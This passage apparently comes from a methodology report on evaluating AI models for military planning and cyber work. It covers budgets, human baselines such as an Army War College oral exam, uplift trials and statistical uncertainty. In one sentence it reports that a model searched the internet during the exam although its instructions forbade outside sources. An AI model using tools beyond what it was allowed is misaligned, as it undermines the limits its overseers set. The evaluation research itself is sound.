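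Giving each model the same number of tokens is best for tracking progress over several rounds of evaluation, because prices change. It is less fair when comparing models from different companies, which divide text into tokens differently. Giving each model the same amount of money shows buyers what each can do for the same price, as long as the total includes paid tools as well as the model. Giving each model the same amount of time suits work with a deadline, though a busy server can slow a model down regardless of its ability.

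An evaluator can also give each model as much computing and money as it can use and report the level at which it stops improving. This is the right way to estimate what a well-funded opponent could do. It is also the most expensive, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the result is undefined if a model never stops improving.

For tasks that a model either completes or fails, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends dividing the cost of all runs by the number of successes. One model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7 per cent of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so each success cost about $224 on average. A criminal who can try again without consequences could easily afford that. The figure would mislead a military unit planning a covert operation, because one failed attempt may alert the target.

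### Publish a curve

No single budget suits all these purposes, so the evaluation should show how each model's score rises with cost. The evaluator should also record the tokens, dollars and minutes for every run, and the prices on that date, so that readers can make whichever comparison they need. METR considers a single score sufficient where the score barely rises with cost, as may be the case for briefs written in one attempt.

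Measuring a curve of success against token budget can cost little more than measuring a single score. If the harness records when an agent retrieves the file, one run of 50 million tokens also shows whether the agent would have succeeded with 5 million or 10 million. Kassianik and colleagues used this method to calculate the effect of lower spending limits from finished runs.

This method has two weaknesses. An agent that knows it has only 5 million tokens may work differently from one that expects 50 million, so the evaluator should check a few points on the curve with separate runs and tell the model its limit in each. The method also doesn't work for a planning brief that the model finishes only at the end, so the evaluator needs separate runs at, say, three budgets.

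### What if a model is still improving at the limit?

AISI's researchers test whether a model's score has plateaued by subtracting its score at half the token limit from its score at the full limit, then dividing by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. The result is the gain in points for a tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat a gain below 1 point as a plateau. If a model scores 52 per cent at 25 million tokens and 55 per cent at 50 million, the gain is 3 ÷ 0.30, or 10 points, so it has not plateaued. The evaluator should report its score as "at least 55 per cent with 50 million tokens". With few runs, chance alone can produce a gain of more than 1 point.

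Raising the token limit may not improve results, even when many runs stop at it. In a joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit on about 81 per cent of the hacking tasks it failed, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely helped.

The cheapest way to find out whether a larger budget would improve results is to extend only the runs that the limit cut short. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) repeated 21 such runs without the cut-off. Some agents improved substantially, but many weak results had other causes. If the money runs out before performance levels off, the evaluator should state how much each failed attempt cost because, as Irregular points out, a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

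Extrapolating the curve is riskier. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the smooth average is better understood through the curves of individual tasks. A straight line through past results may therefore predict poorly if the remaining tasks are of a different kind.

Raising the limit between rounds would make old and new scores hard to compare. For this reason, AISI keeps one series at 2.5 million tokens per task, though it acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. A defence evaluation can report scores at both a fixed low budget and a higher one, often from the same runs.

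### Small hardware and short deadlines

A unit without a network connection can use only a model that fits on its own equipment. In MA-Bench, the fairly small open-weight model Gemma 4 31B came last, and removing the word limit did not improve its result.

Giving a small model more time only partly makes up for its size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of a larger model's computing needs about 25 times as much computing per answer to match it. An answer that takes the larger model one minute would take the smaller one about 25 minutes on the same hardware, and field hardware is usually slower. Small models also gain less from extra tokens on long, difficult tasks, and every model eventually stops improving as tokens are added.

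The price per token means little when the model runs on equipment the unit already owns. The evaluator should instead plot the score against minutes of running time on a named device, and report the memory and electricity the model used. A result from a data centre can't replace this test, even for a model with the same name, because the field version may be compressed.

When a commander needs an answer within five minutes, an answer that arrives after six should score zero. The clock should run from the request to the finished answer, including tool calls and network delays. *AgentBalance* (2025) calculates scores separately for limits on cost and on delay, which would suit this case. A unit with a data centre can run ten attempts at once and lose little time, but someone still has to choose the best answer before the deadline. A single small computer would have to share its capacity between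 the attempts.

### What does one round cost?

The computing cost is the number of models × scenarios × runs per scenario × the price per run. For example, the university team might test ten models on ten planning packets, 70 short cyber tasks and one long cyber range.

An average packet in MA-Bench has about 138,000 characters (roughly 35,000 tokens). If a brief and the reasoning behind it take 8,000 tokens, and the provider charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a brief costs about $0.40. Allowing $0.50 for the judge brings the total to $0.90. For the short cyber tasks, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens. A run on the long range might cost $200, somewhat more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy. The expert hours below are rough assumptions, priced at $100 an hour.

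| Part of the round | Runs | Computing | Expert hours | Expert cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 | $270 | 1,600 | $160,000 |
| Short cyber tasks | 10 × 70 × 5 = 3,500 | $35,000 | 200 | $20,000 |
| Long cyber range | 10 × 1 × 10 = 100 | $20,000 | 400 | $40,000 |
| Total | 3,900 | $55,270 | 2,200 | $220,000 |

The round costs about $275,000, excluding any comparison with human performance. The team should keep a reserve, perhaps a quarter of the computing budget, because *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use varies widely even between runs of the same task.

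### Where to save

Nearly all the money for the planning evaluation goes on experts. Writing one brief per packet instead of three would save only $180 and make the scores less reliable. Reusing seven sealed packets from the previous round and writing three new ones would save about $110,000, with little harm as long as the old packets have not leaked. The team should not economise on checking the judge, which takes about 25 hours in total and costs $2,500 if four planners each grade 190 verdicts at two minutes a verdict.

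In cyber operations, computing is a larger share of the cost, and runs that have stopped making progress use much of that computing. In their non-cyber tests, AISI's researchers ended any run in which the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. A similar rule could stop a cyber agent that keeps repeating a failed attack, but it should not stop one that is merely slow, because some attacks succeed only late in a run.

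The team can also drop tasks that no longer distinguish between models. *DeltaSelect* (2026) describes how to choose the most informative tasks that fit a fixed budget. Dropping the 18 easiest of the 70 short tasks would remove 900 runs, but it would save less than $9,000 because easy tasks usually finish early. A few easy tasks should stay in the set as a check on the harness.

A buyer who only needs to find the best model can save much more by testing every candidate cheaply and spending the rest of the budget on the leaders. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), this method met its target for choosing a software agent at 6.6 per cent of the cost of testing everything. It is less suitable for a public round, which needs a reliable score for every model. It could also eliminate a model that scores poorly at first but does best with a large budget.

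## What human performance should the scores be compared with?

If a model meets 12 of the 20 requirements for the river crossing, the score alone doesn't show whether it plans better or worse than a staff officer. NIST notes, in a list of open questions about measuring AI, that many evaluations lack a relevant human baseline. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Human baselines are expensive to produce, so evaluators often use a cheaper comparison.

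| Comparison | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's estimate of how long the task takes a person | Roughly how difficult the task is | Nobody has timed anyone |
| People who do the same task | Whether the model does better than those people | High cost, and the result depends on who takes part |
| The pass mark of an existing examination | Whether the model meets a standard set for people | The standard may rely on experience that only people have |
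| People with AI against people without it | How much the model helps | The model may be out of date before the results appear |

### How long would an expert take?

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, shows how uncertain estimates of human completion time can be. In the paper that introduced it, Folkerts and colleagues estimated that the 32-step attack would take an expert about 14 hours. Since April 2026, AISI has estimated 20 hours, without giving a reason for the change. AISI may have asked different experts or altered the network, or the higher figure may allow for time lost on dead ends.

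The change affects claims about how much human work a model's completed steps represent, but not the number of steps it completes. A model that finishes the range has done less than two working days of expert work by the earlier estimate, and two and a half by the later one.

An evaluator who has to rely on estimates should publish how many experts gave one, how far they disagreed and whether any of them had tried the task. Timing two or three people on part of the range would be a fairly easy way to check the estimates. If they need six hours for steps that the experts estimated would take three, the experts' estimate of the total time is probably too low as well.

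Labels based on experience are also estimates unless people with that much experience have attempted the tasks. AISI, for example, rates 25 of its 70 short cyber tasks as suitable for someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, and 19 for someone with three to ten.

### Time horizons

Like AISI, METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of an expert's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length at which a model should succeed half the time. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks under much the same conditions as the models. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Such a curve can take this form:

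success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and k determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with an h of 8 hours and a k of 1 would succeed on 89 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 50 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent time horizon is therefore two hours, which matters more than the 50 per cent horizon to a headquarters that needs reliable work.

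The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing every eight-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

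*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a program can check. At that rate of doubling, the difference between 14 and 20 hours for The Last Ones equals almost two months of progress.

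METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mission analysis is probably more like these tasks than like software work, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can do more than half of a planning staff's week.

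### How good are the human times?

For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If five officers attempt a planning task and three finish, in 4, 6 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 4 × 6 × 9, or 6 hours. If the other two gave up after 12 hours but had instead continued until they finished, the geometric mean for all five would have been at least 7.9 hours. Leaving out failures makes the task look shorter than it is, which understates the horizon of a model that can do it.

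ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR suspects that its horizons are too high, because someone who does the job every day has background knowledge that its testers lack and would probably be faster.

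Human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the times for these tasks are guesses more often than the times for shorter ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help, but timing people on them is slow and expensive.

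Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) examined 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

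The speed of progress is more certain than the time horizons, because the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

A defence evaluator could calculate a time horizon for planning, but would need many tasks of very different lengths, from a ten-minute check of a fuel table to a week of mission analysis. MA-Bench's ten packets all call for the same kind of brief, so they would provide data at only one end of that range.

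### Four models take the Army War College examination

In February and March 2026, faculty at the US Army War College gave four commercial models the oral examination that students there take after their core classes. The students are senior officers on a ten-month course. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) calls this test MilBench.

Each student answers three questions from a list of twelve that they know in advance. For each question, the student speaks for five minutes without books and then takes follow-up questions for ten. The answer must draw on at least two courses and on historical or current examples. Faculty members who haven't taught the student grade the integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication, and the student needs at least a B in each to pass.

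The models took the examination by voice. Three panels, eight examiners in total, each tested all four models with two or three of the students' questions, made up their own follow-ups, and graded with the students' rubric. Every model received the same opening prompt, but no syllabus or course readings.

| Model | Mean grade | Letter | Lowest and highest grades | Number of grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
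| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A | 3.33 to 4.33 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 2.67 to 3.67 | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 3.00 to 3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ | 3.00 to 3.67 | 13 |

On this scale, a B is 3.00, an A is 4.00 and an A-plus is 4.33. All four models passed, and Claude's lead over the others was statistically significant.

The follow-up questions exposed weaknesses that a written test might have missed. ChatGPT's first answers lasted about 30 seconds, even when the examiners wanted at least five minutes, and it described an outdated system for acquiring equipment as current. Gemini confused the Army's operational concept with the joint one. When challenged, all four models tended to concede instead of defending their answers. An officer who relies on a model to test a plan would want it to stick to a correct answer.

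Claude's answers were unusually long, and its first answers to one panel lasted nine or ten minutes. One examiner gave it an A-plus in every category and doubted that any student would ever be as comprehensive, while another preferred a student who takes a position and defends it. Longer answers give examiners more to reward, so some of Claude's lead may come from length, as some of the differences in MA-Bench did before it had a word limit.

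### What does a pass mean for a model?

A student with a B-minus in any category fails, and ChatGPT's lowest grade, 2.67, is a B-minus. Boyce and colleagues still count every session as a pass because the combined grades were all B or higher. If a panel gave that B-minus as its final grade for the category, ChatGPT would have failed the session under the students' rule.

All eight examiners were volunteers who knew they were grading AI, and their attitudes may have affected the results. Those who often used language models tended to rate the AI below average, while one who used them only occasionally found that the models exceeded expectations. Another examiner gave the models grades in the A range but, in the survey afterwards, predicted below-average to failing grades. Boyce and colleagues suggest that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts.

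Transcripts would also remove the effect of voice faults. After 10 to 15 minutes, Gemini's voice became deeper and more garbled, and by the third question examiners could hardly recognise it. Its answers also became repetitive. An examiner who hears both problems at once can't easily judge how much worse the strategic thinking has become. A buyer who plans to use the voice product needs to know about the voice faults, but those faults don't show how well the model would write a strategy paper.

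The conditions also differed from the students' in ways that could help or hurt the models. The models' sessions lasted from 15 minutes to an hour, whereas Boyce and colleagues give the length of a student's examination as 90 minutes in one place and typically 60 in another. A shorter session gives examiners less chance to find gaps in a model's knowledge. On the other hand, the models hadn't taken the courses the rubric is based on. In one session, ChatGPT searched the internet even though its instructions forbade outside sources.

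Six of the eight examiners, judging from memory, rated the AI as average or better compared with graduating students. Boyce and colleagues don't compare the models' grades with those of that year's students, so readers can't tell whether a B-plus is above or below what most students get. Mixing student transcripts with the models' and grading them all blind would show how the two compare.

Even if grades could be compared perfectly, the pass mark would be a problem because the examination assumes practical knowledge that a model may lack. The college gives the examination to officers with decades of service, and it counts for less than 10 per cent of their final grade. Examiners don't need to check that these officers know whether a heavy tank can cross a weak bridge. A model can discuss deterrence theory well and still overlook that kind of problem. In MA-Bench, the models met only about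 half of the requirements that, like the bridge question, involved combining documents.

Boyce and colleagues similarly conclude that commercial models have the strategic knowledge the examination measures, but that MilBench doesn't replicate the judgement and reasoning an officer needs. They leave open whether a model could make high-stakes strategic decisions by itself. They think the models aren't ready for high-stakes roles in which leaders would depend on them, because the models tend to give way and decline over a session. They have published their prompt, rubric and surveys, so other colleges can repeat the test with better controls.

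### What a sound human baseline needs

Comparing the model with people who do the same task is more direct than comparing it with a pass mark, if the evaluator chooses the conditions carefully and reports them. MA-Bench has no human baseline of this kind, because its four planners graded verdicts but didn't write briefs. The team with the river crossing could set one up as follows.

| Choice | What the team does | Reason |
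|---|---|---|
| People | Recruits officers who have worked on a planning staff in the past three years | A model that beats cadets may still be worse than a staff officer |
| Number | Finds twelve officers | With only two or three, one unusual officer can shift the average |
| Training | Gives everyone a practice packet | Nobody should lose points by misunderstanding the format |
| Time | Allows eight hours and saves each draft every two hours | The drafts show how the comparison depends on time |
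| Tools | Provides maps, doctrine and a calculator, but no AI | Otherwise the baseline would partly measure another model |
| Pay | Pays a normal hourly rate and a bonus for good briefs | People with nothing to gain may stop early |
| Blinding | Puts all briefs in one format and hides who wrote them | Graders may be kinder or harsher to a model |

The officers should also work from the model's prompt and keep to the same word limit.

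Suppose the twelve officers meet 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 of the requirements. Their average is 10.75, so a model that meets 12 does better than the average officer but worse than the best three. A commander can see both facts if all twelve scores are published, but not if the model is only described as "human-level". The officers' briefs also help to check the rubric, since a requirement that even the best officers miss may be faulty.

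The ban on AI is the most debatable choice in the table, because many officers now use models daily and a baseline without AI reflects how staffs used to work. It is still the right baseline for comparing a model's abilities with a person's. Someone deciding whether to replace an existing tool should compare the new model with officers who use that tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that many definitions of dangerous or expert-level ability don't specify whether the people in the comparison have AI.

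Cost limits the human comparison. Twelve officers working eight hours each at $100 an hour would cost $9,600 per packet. A realistic planning team of four officers working a 40-hour week would cost $16,000 per brief. Three such briefs for each of ten packets would cost $480,000, well above the $275,000 estimated earlier for a whole round without a human comparison. A sensible compromise would be to have individual officers write briefs for three or four packets and full teams write them for one. The teams' briefs would show how much individual officers understate what a staff can do.

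As long as a packet stays sealed and unchanged, the team can reuse the officers' briefs on it as the baseline for later models. It should regrade those briefs whenever it changes the judge.

### Do people do better with AI?

A model that outperforms most officers may still not help them much. An uplift study measures that help directly by comparing people with and without AI. The evaluator randomly assigns who gets the AI, so that the two groups are alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else. The uplift is the difference between the groups' average results.

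If 20 officers with a model meet 14 requirements on average and 20 without one meet 10, the uplift is 4 requirements. The evaluator should decide in advance to measure requirements met, along with any other outcomes that matter, such as hours spent or the number of serious mistakes. An officer who saves three hours but passes on an invented fact may not have gained anything.

Comparing teams that use AI with teams that don't can mislead if the teams weren't randomly assigned. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking competition in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 teams of people alone. Experienced teams with AI did much better than those without, but less skilled teams with AI did worse. If the teams chose whether to use AI, the strongest experienced teams may have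 been the quickest to adopt it, and struggling beginners may have turned to it for help. Those choices could produce both results even if the AI made no difference.

Testing the model alone is also useful. Suppose it meets 12 requirements by itself, officers without it meet 10 and officers with it meet 12. The uplift is 2, but the officers have added nothing measurable to the model's work. If officers with the model meet 15, each has contributed something the other missed, which is a much better reason to use them together.

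### RAND's trial on cyberattacks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant published trial, which AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks from start to finish. Half could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

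On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with a technical background. Differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

These results are weak evidence that AI helped little. With 40 people in each group and a 30 per cent completion rate without AI, for example, an 18-point gain has a margin of error of about 21 points. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect a security agency would care about. The harder attacks were even less informative, because a task that no one completes can't show whether AI helps. Partial results were more useful, and novices gained most on the early questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave the novices basic skills or the motivation to continue.

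Among people who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because it includes only those who finished. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, their times would make the AI group look slower.

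Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those people needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore probably understates how much the models could have helped without safeguards.

The trial's results were already out of date when RAND published them on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, RAND reported that Claude Code, an agent running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, had solved each of the challenges in under an hour. The models cost less than $20 in total, and the prompts contained no real cyber knowledge. People in the trial had eight hours and access to a chatbot. The follow-up was not an uplift study, because it did not randomly assign people to work with or without the agent, but it makes the trial's findings a poor guide to what a novice could do by the summer of 2026.

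### When models and users change during a trial

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in fields from biosecurity to law. The median study had 110 participants. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, so the interviews may not reflect how developers run their own trials.

One practitioner found that a model refused more requests after an update, although its name had not changed. If everyone in a trial receives such an update at the same time, the trial still measures the effect of AI, but the product has changed partway through. If some people finish before the update and others start after it, they have in effect used different models. Practitioners want developers to keep a fixed version available until a study ends. This makes the result easier to interpret, though the result may describe a model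 that few people still use.

Users also change with practice, and a beginner who gains little from a model at first may gain much more after six months, so a trial can underestimate the long-term benefit. Evaluators can measure people's experience before the trial, train everyone to a common standard, or group people by experience before randomly choosing who gets the AI. Each approach measures something slightly different. Training makes sense for a unit that will train its staff anyway, but the results would overstate how much an untrained officer gains from the portal.

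People assigned to work without AI may also use it secretly. If 5 of the 20 officers in that group do so and meet 14 requirements instead of 10, the group's average rises from 10 to 11 and the measured uplift falls from 4 to 3. Some practitioners lend participants restricted laptops or monitor their use. Others let participants admit at the end, without penalty, that they broke the rules. A military trial could use a supervised room with no outside connection, which would suit a one-day task better than a month of ordinary staff work.

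Officers know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. It is easier to hide this from the graders, by putting all the briefs in a common format. Kelly and colleagues also advise choosing the unit of random assignment to match how people interact. Because officers on a planning staff share ideas, this means assigning whole teams rather than individuals, which requires many more officers.

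METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a study design that doesn't need a group working without AI. In a pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants have less reason to cheat when everyone has a good model. The method suits a headquarters deciding whether to upgrade, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

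Guidance for such trials is recent. Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines, including fixing the model version and publishing the analysis plan. For new claims about cause and effect, they set a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. That reduces false alarms, but a trial would need about 70 per cent more participants to keep the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Where staff officers are scarce, it may be more practical to report the size of the effect with its margin of error and then repeat the trial.

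NIST will accept comments on SP 2400-801, its November draft about uplift studies, until 22 February 2027. A team planning a trial this winter may therefore have to revise its methods when the final version appears.

No public trial appears to have randomly assigned military planners to work with or without AI. A first trial could be fairly small. Each officer could write one brief with the model and another without it, on different packets and in random order, so that differences in skill between officers largely cancel out. Half the officers would use the model on the river crossing packet and half on the airfield packet, in case one is harder. Using one fixed version of the model and finishing in two days would limit changes in both the model and the officers. However, officers who start with the model might copy its approach in their second brief. The team could check for this by comparing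 their unaided briefs with those of officers who worked without the model first.

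## How uncertain is a score, and when has ability really changed between rounds?

If the university team repeated its planning evaluation with ten different packets, the scores would change even though the models had not. Some packets suit a model better than others, a model writes a different brief on every run, and the grader's verdicts vary. The team needs to estimate these sources of error separately, because a method that reduces one may have almost no effect on another.

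### More runs cannot replace more scenarios

Suppose a model's true average differs from scenario to scenario with a standard deviation of s(scenario), and its runs on any one scenario scatter around that average with a standard deviation of s(run). With I scenarios and K runs of each, the variance of the overall score is:

s²(scenario) ÷ I + s²(run) ÷ (I × K)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Extra runs reduce only the second term of the variance. The table shows the effect when s(scenario) is 0.12 and s(run) is 0.08, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1.

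| Scenarios | Runs of each | Briefs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | ±0.089 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | ±0.080 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±0.075 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | ±0.052 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | ±0.040 |

With three runs per scenario, the ten scenario averages have a standard deviation of about 0.13. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 0.041 and a margin of ±0.08, about the same as in MA-Bench. Even a hundred runs per scenario would hardly narrow the margin, but spreading the same thirty briefs over thirty scenarios would narrow it considerably. Halving the margin takes about forty scenarios, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. The thirty extra scenario packets would cost about $480,000, at the earlier budget's rate of roughly $16,000 of expert time each.

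Even ±0.08 is slightly too narrow. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the ten scenarios many times and measuring how much the average varies. Bootstrapping tends to understate the uncertainty when there are so few scenarios. Using a t-distribution, which accounts for the spread itself being an estimate, would widen the margin to about ±0.09.

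Treating MA-Bench's 1,257 items as independent would be a much larger mistake, because a model that misreads one document may fail several items together. It would make the best model's score of 62 per cent seem to have a margin of error of less than 3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging the runs within each scenario and treating the scenario as the unit of analysis.

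Extra runs help more when each run can only pass or fail. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, running each question twice cuts the score's variance by a third, and running it six times cuts it by five-ninths. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make the runs agree. At a lower temperature, a model may always pass a question it would otherwise get right 60 per cent of the time, and always fail one it would otherwise get right 40 per cent of the time. This increases the variance between questions, which triples in Miller's example.

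### The grader's share of the error

More scenarios can't remove all of the grader's error either. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that nine model judges gave to answers from chat benchmarks. Judges differ in strictness, which has little effect on a comparison, but they also differ in which models they favour. If an evaluator uses a single judge, its preference for one model raises that model's score in every scenario, so the error doesn't average out.

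On the four question sets that Anand examined, a single judge could not reliably detect differences smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, even with unlimited questions. Published papers reported a median improvement of 0.28. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. Results were better with the six current judges, but a single judge was still not reliable enough on one set.

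On the same briefs in MA-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Qwen3.8-Max by 0.514 to 0.465 when GPT-5.6 is the judge, but trails by 0.524 to 0.544 when Gemini 3.1 Pro is. The judges' overall rankings agree closely, but one judge's scores aren't enough to tell which of these two models is better.

The grader's share of the error depends on the test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between three judges accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in the average score on a safety benchmark, and their disagreement over particular items for another 17 per cent. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. In a multiple-choice test scored against an answer key, most of the variance came from the questions. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies judges, prompts and runs, to find out where extra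 money would help. On the safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompts would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much and reduce the standard error by only another 5 per cent.

A planning evaluation is probably more like the safety benchmark than the multiple-choice test. A second judge, which cyber ranges don't need, would cost the team about $150 for 300 briefs, far less than one new packet.

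Comparing briefs in pairs, instead of scoring each one, almost eliminated the judges' preferences for particular models in Anand's data. But a brief won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second, so the judge has to see every pair in both orders. Anand also found that, at first, 99.8 per cent of the repeated judgments were identical copies because the service was returning stored responses. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent. The same fault could make a model under test look more consistent than it is.

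### Did Claude Mythos Preview improve between April and May?

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on AISI's range The Last Ones in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities.

The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable with ten runs, but an exact interval is easy to calculate. It excludes only the true success rates that would make the observed result, or a more extreme one, very unlikely. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, and for 6 successes from about 26 to 88 per cent.

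Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two rates differ, so the evaluator also needs to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test takes the nine successes in the twenty runs and calculates how often chance would divide them at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 if the version made no difference. This would happen 37 per cent of the time (p = 0.37), so the results are quite compatible with no change. With ten runs each, the newer checkpoint would have had to succeed nine times for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

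Ten runs are too few to rule out a large improvement, so the test doesn't show that the model stayed the same. The true change could be anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. AISI would need about 50 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent. At $200 a run, that would cost $20,000.

The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. If the earlier version also made ten attempts, the p-value is 0.21 for Cooling Tower alone and about 0.07 for a test that combines both ranges. An improvement is more likely than it would be based on The Last Ones alone, but the completion counts don't establish it. The number of steps completed in each run might, because it contains more information than success or failure.

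### How much do MilBench's 57 grades show?

Boyce and colleagues used an F-test to check whether the four models' grades in the Army War College examination really differed. The test compares the differences between the models' average grades with the scatter of each model's own grades, and it gave a p-value below 0.001.

The published degrees of freedom don't match the table. The four sample sizes are 15, 13, 16 and 13, a total of 57. With four models, the test should have 3 and 53 degrees of freedom, but the article gives 3 and 54 and mentions 58 observations. Either the table omits a grade or the test included one too many. Each examiner also assessed three categories, yet neither 13 nor 16 is a multiple of three, so some grades appear to be missing. These errors matter little by themselves, because the means and standard deviations in the table give an F of about 18.9, close to the published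 17.9.

It matters more that the test treats every grade as a separate piece of evidence. An examiner who was impressed by Claude's structured answers probably gave it higher grades in all three categories. Examiners on the same panel also heard the same session, and an awkward question could have lowered all their grades together. A simple formula shows how much information such grades contain:

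effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of grades, m is the number in each related group, and ρ is the correlation within a group. If each examiner gave three grades with a correlation of 0.6, the 57 grades count as 57 ÷ 2.2, or about 26 independent ones. If the whole panel is the group, with about five grades for each model and a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 19. The article doesn't give the individual grades, so these correlations are assumptions.

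With this correction, there are 19 effective grades, or about five per model, and Claude's lead of 0.60 over the next model is still about three standard errors. A cruder check, which needs no assumption about the correlation, is that Claude came first with all three panels. If the four models were equally good, one of them would do that by chance about once in 16 times. The lead is therefore probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than p < 0.001 implies. This kind of correction cannot remove the effect of long answers or of the examiners' attitudes to AI.

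### Accuracy on this test or on all such tasks?

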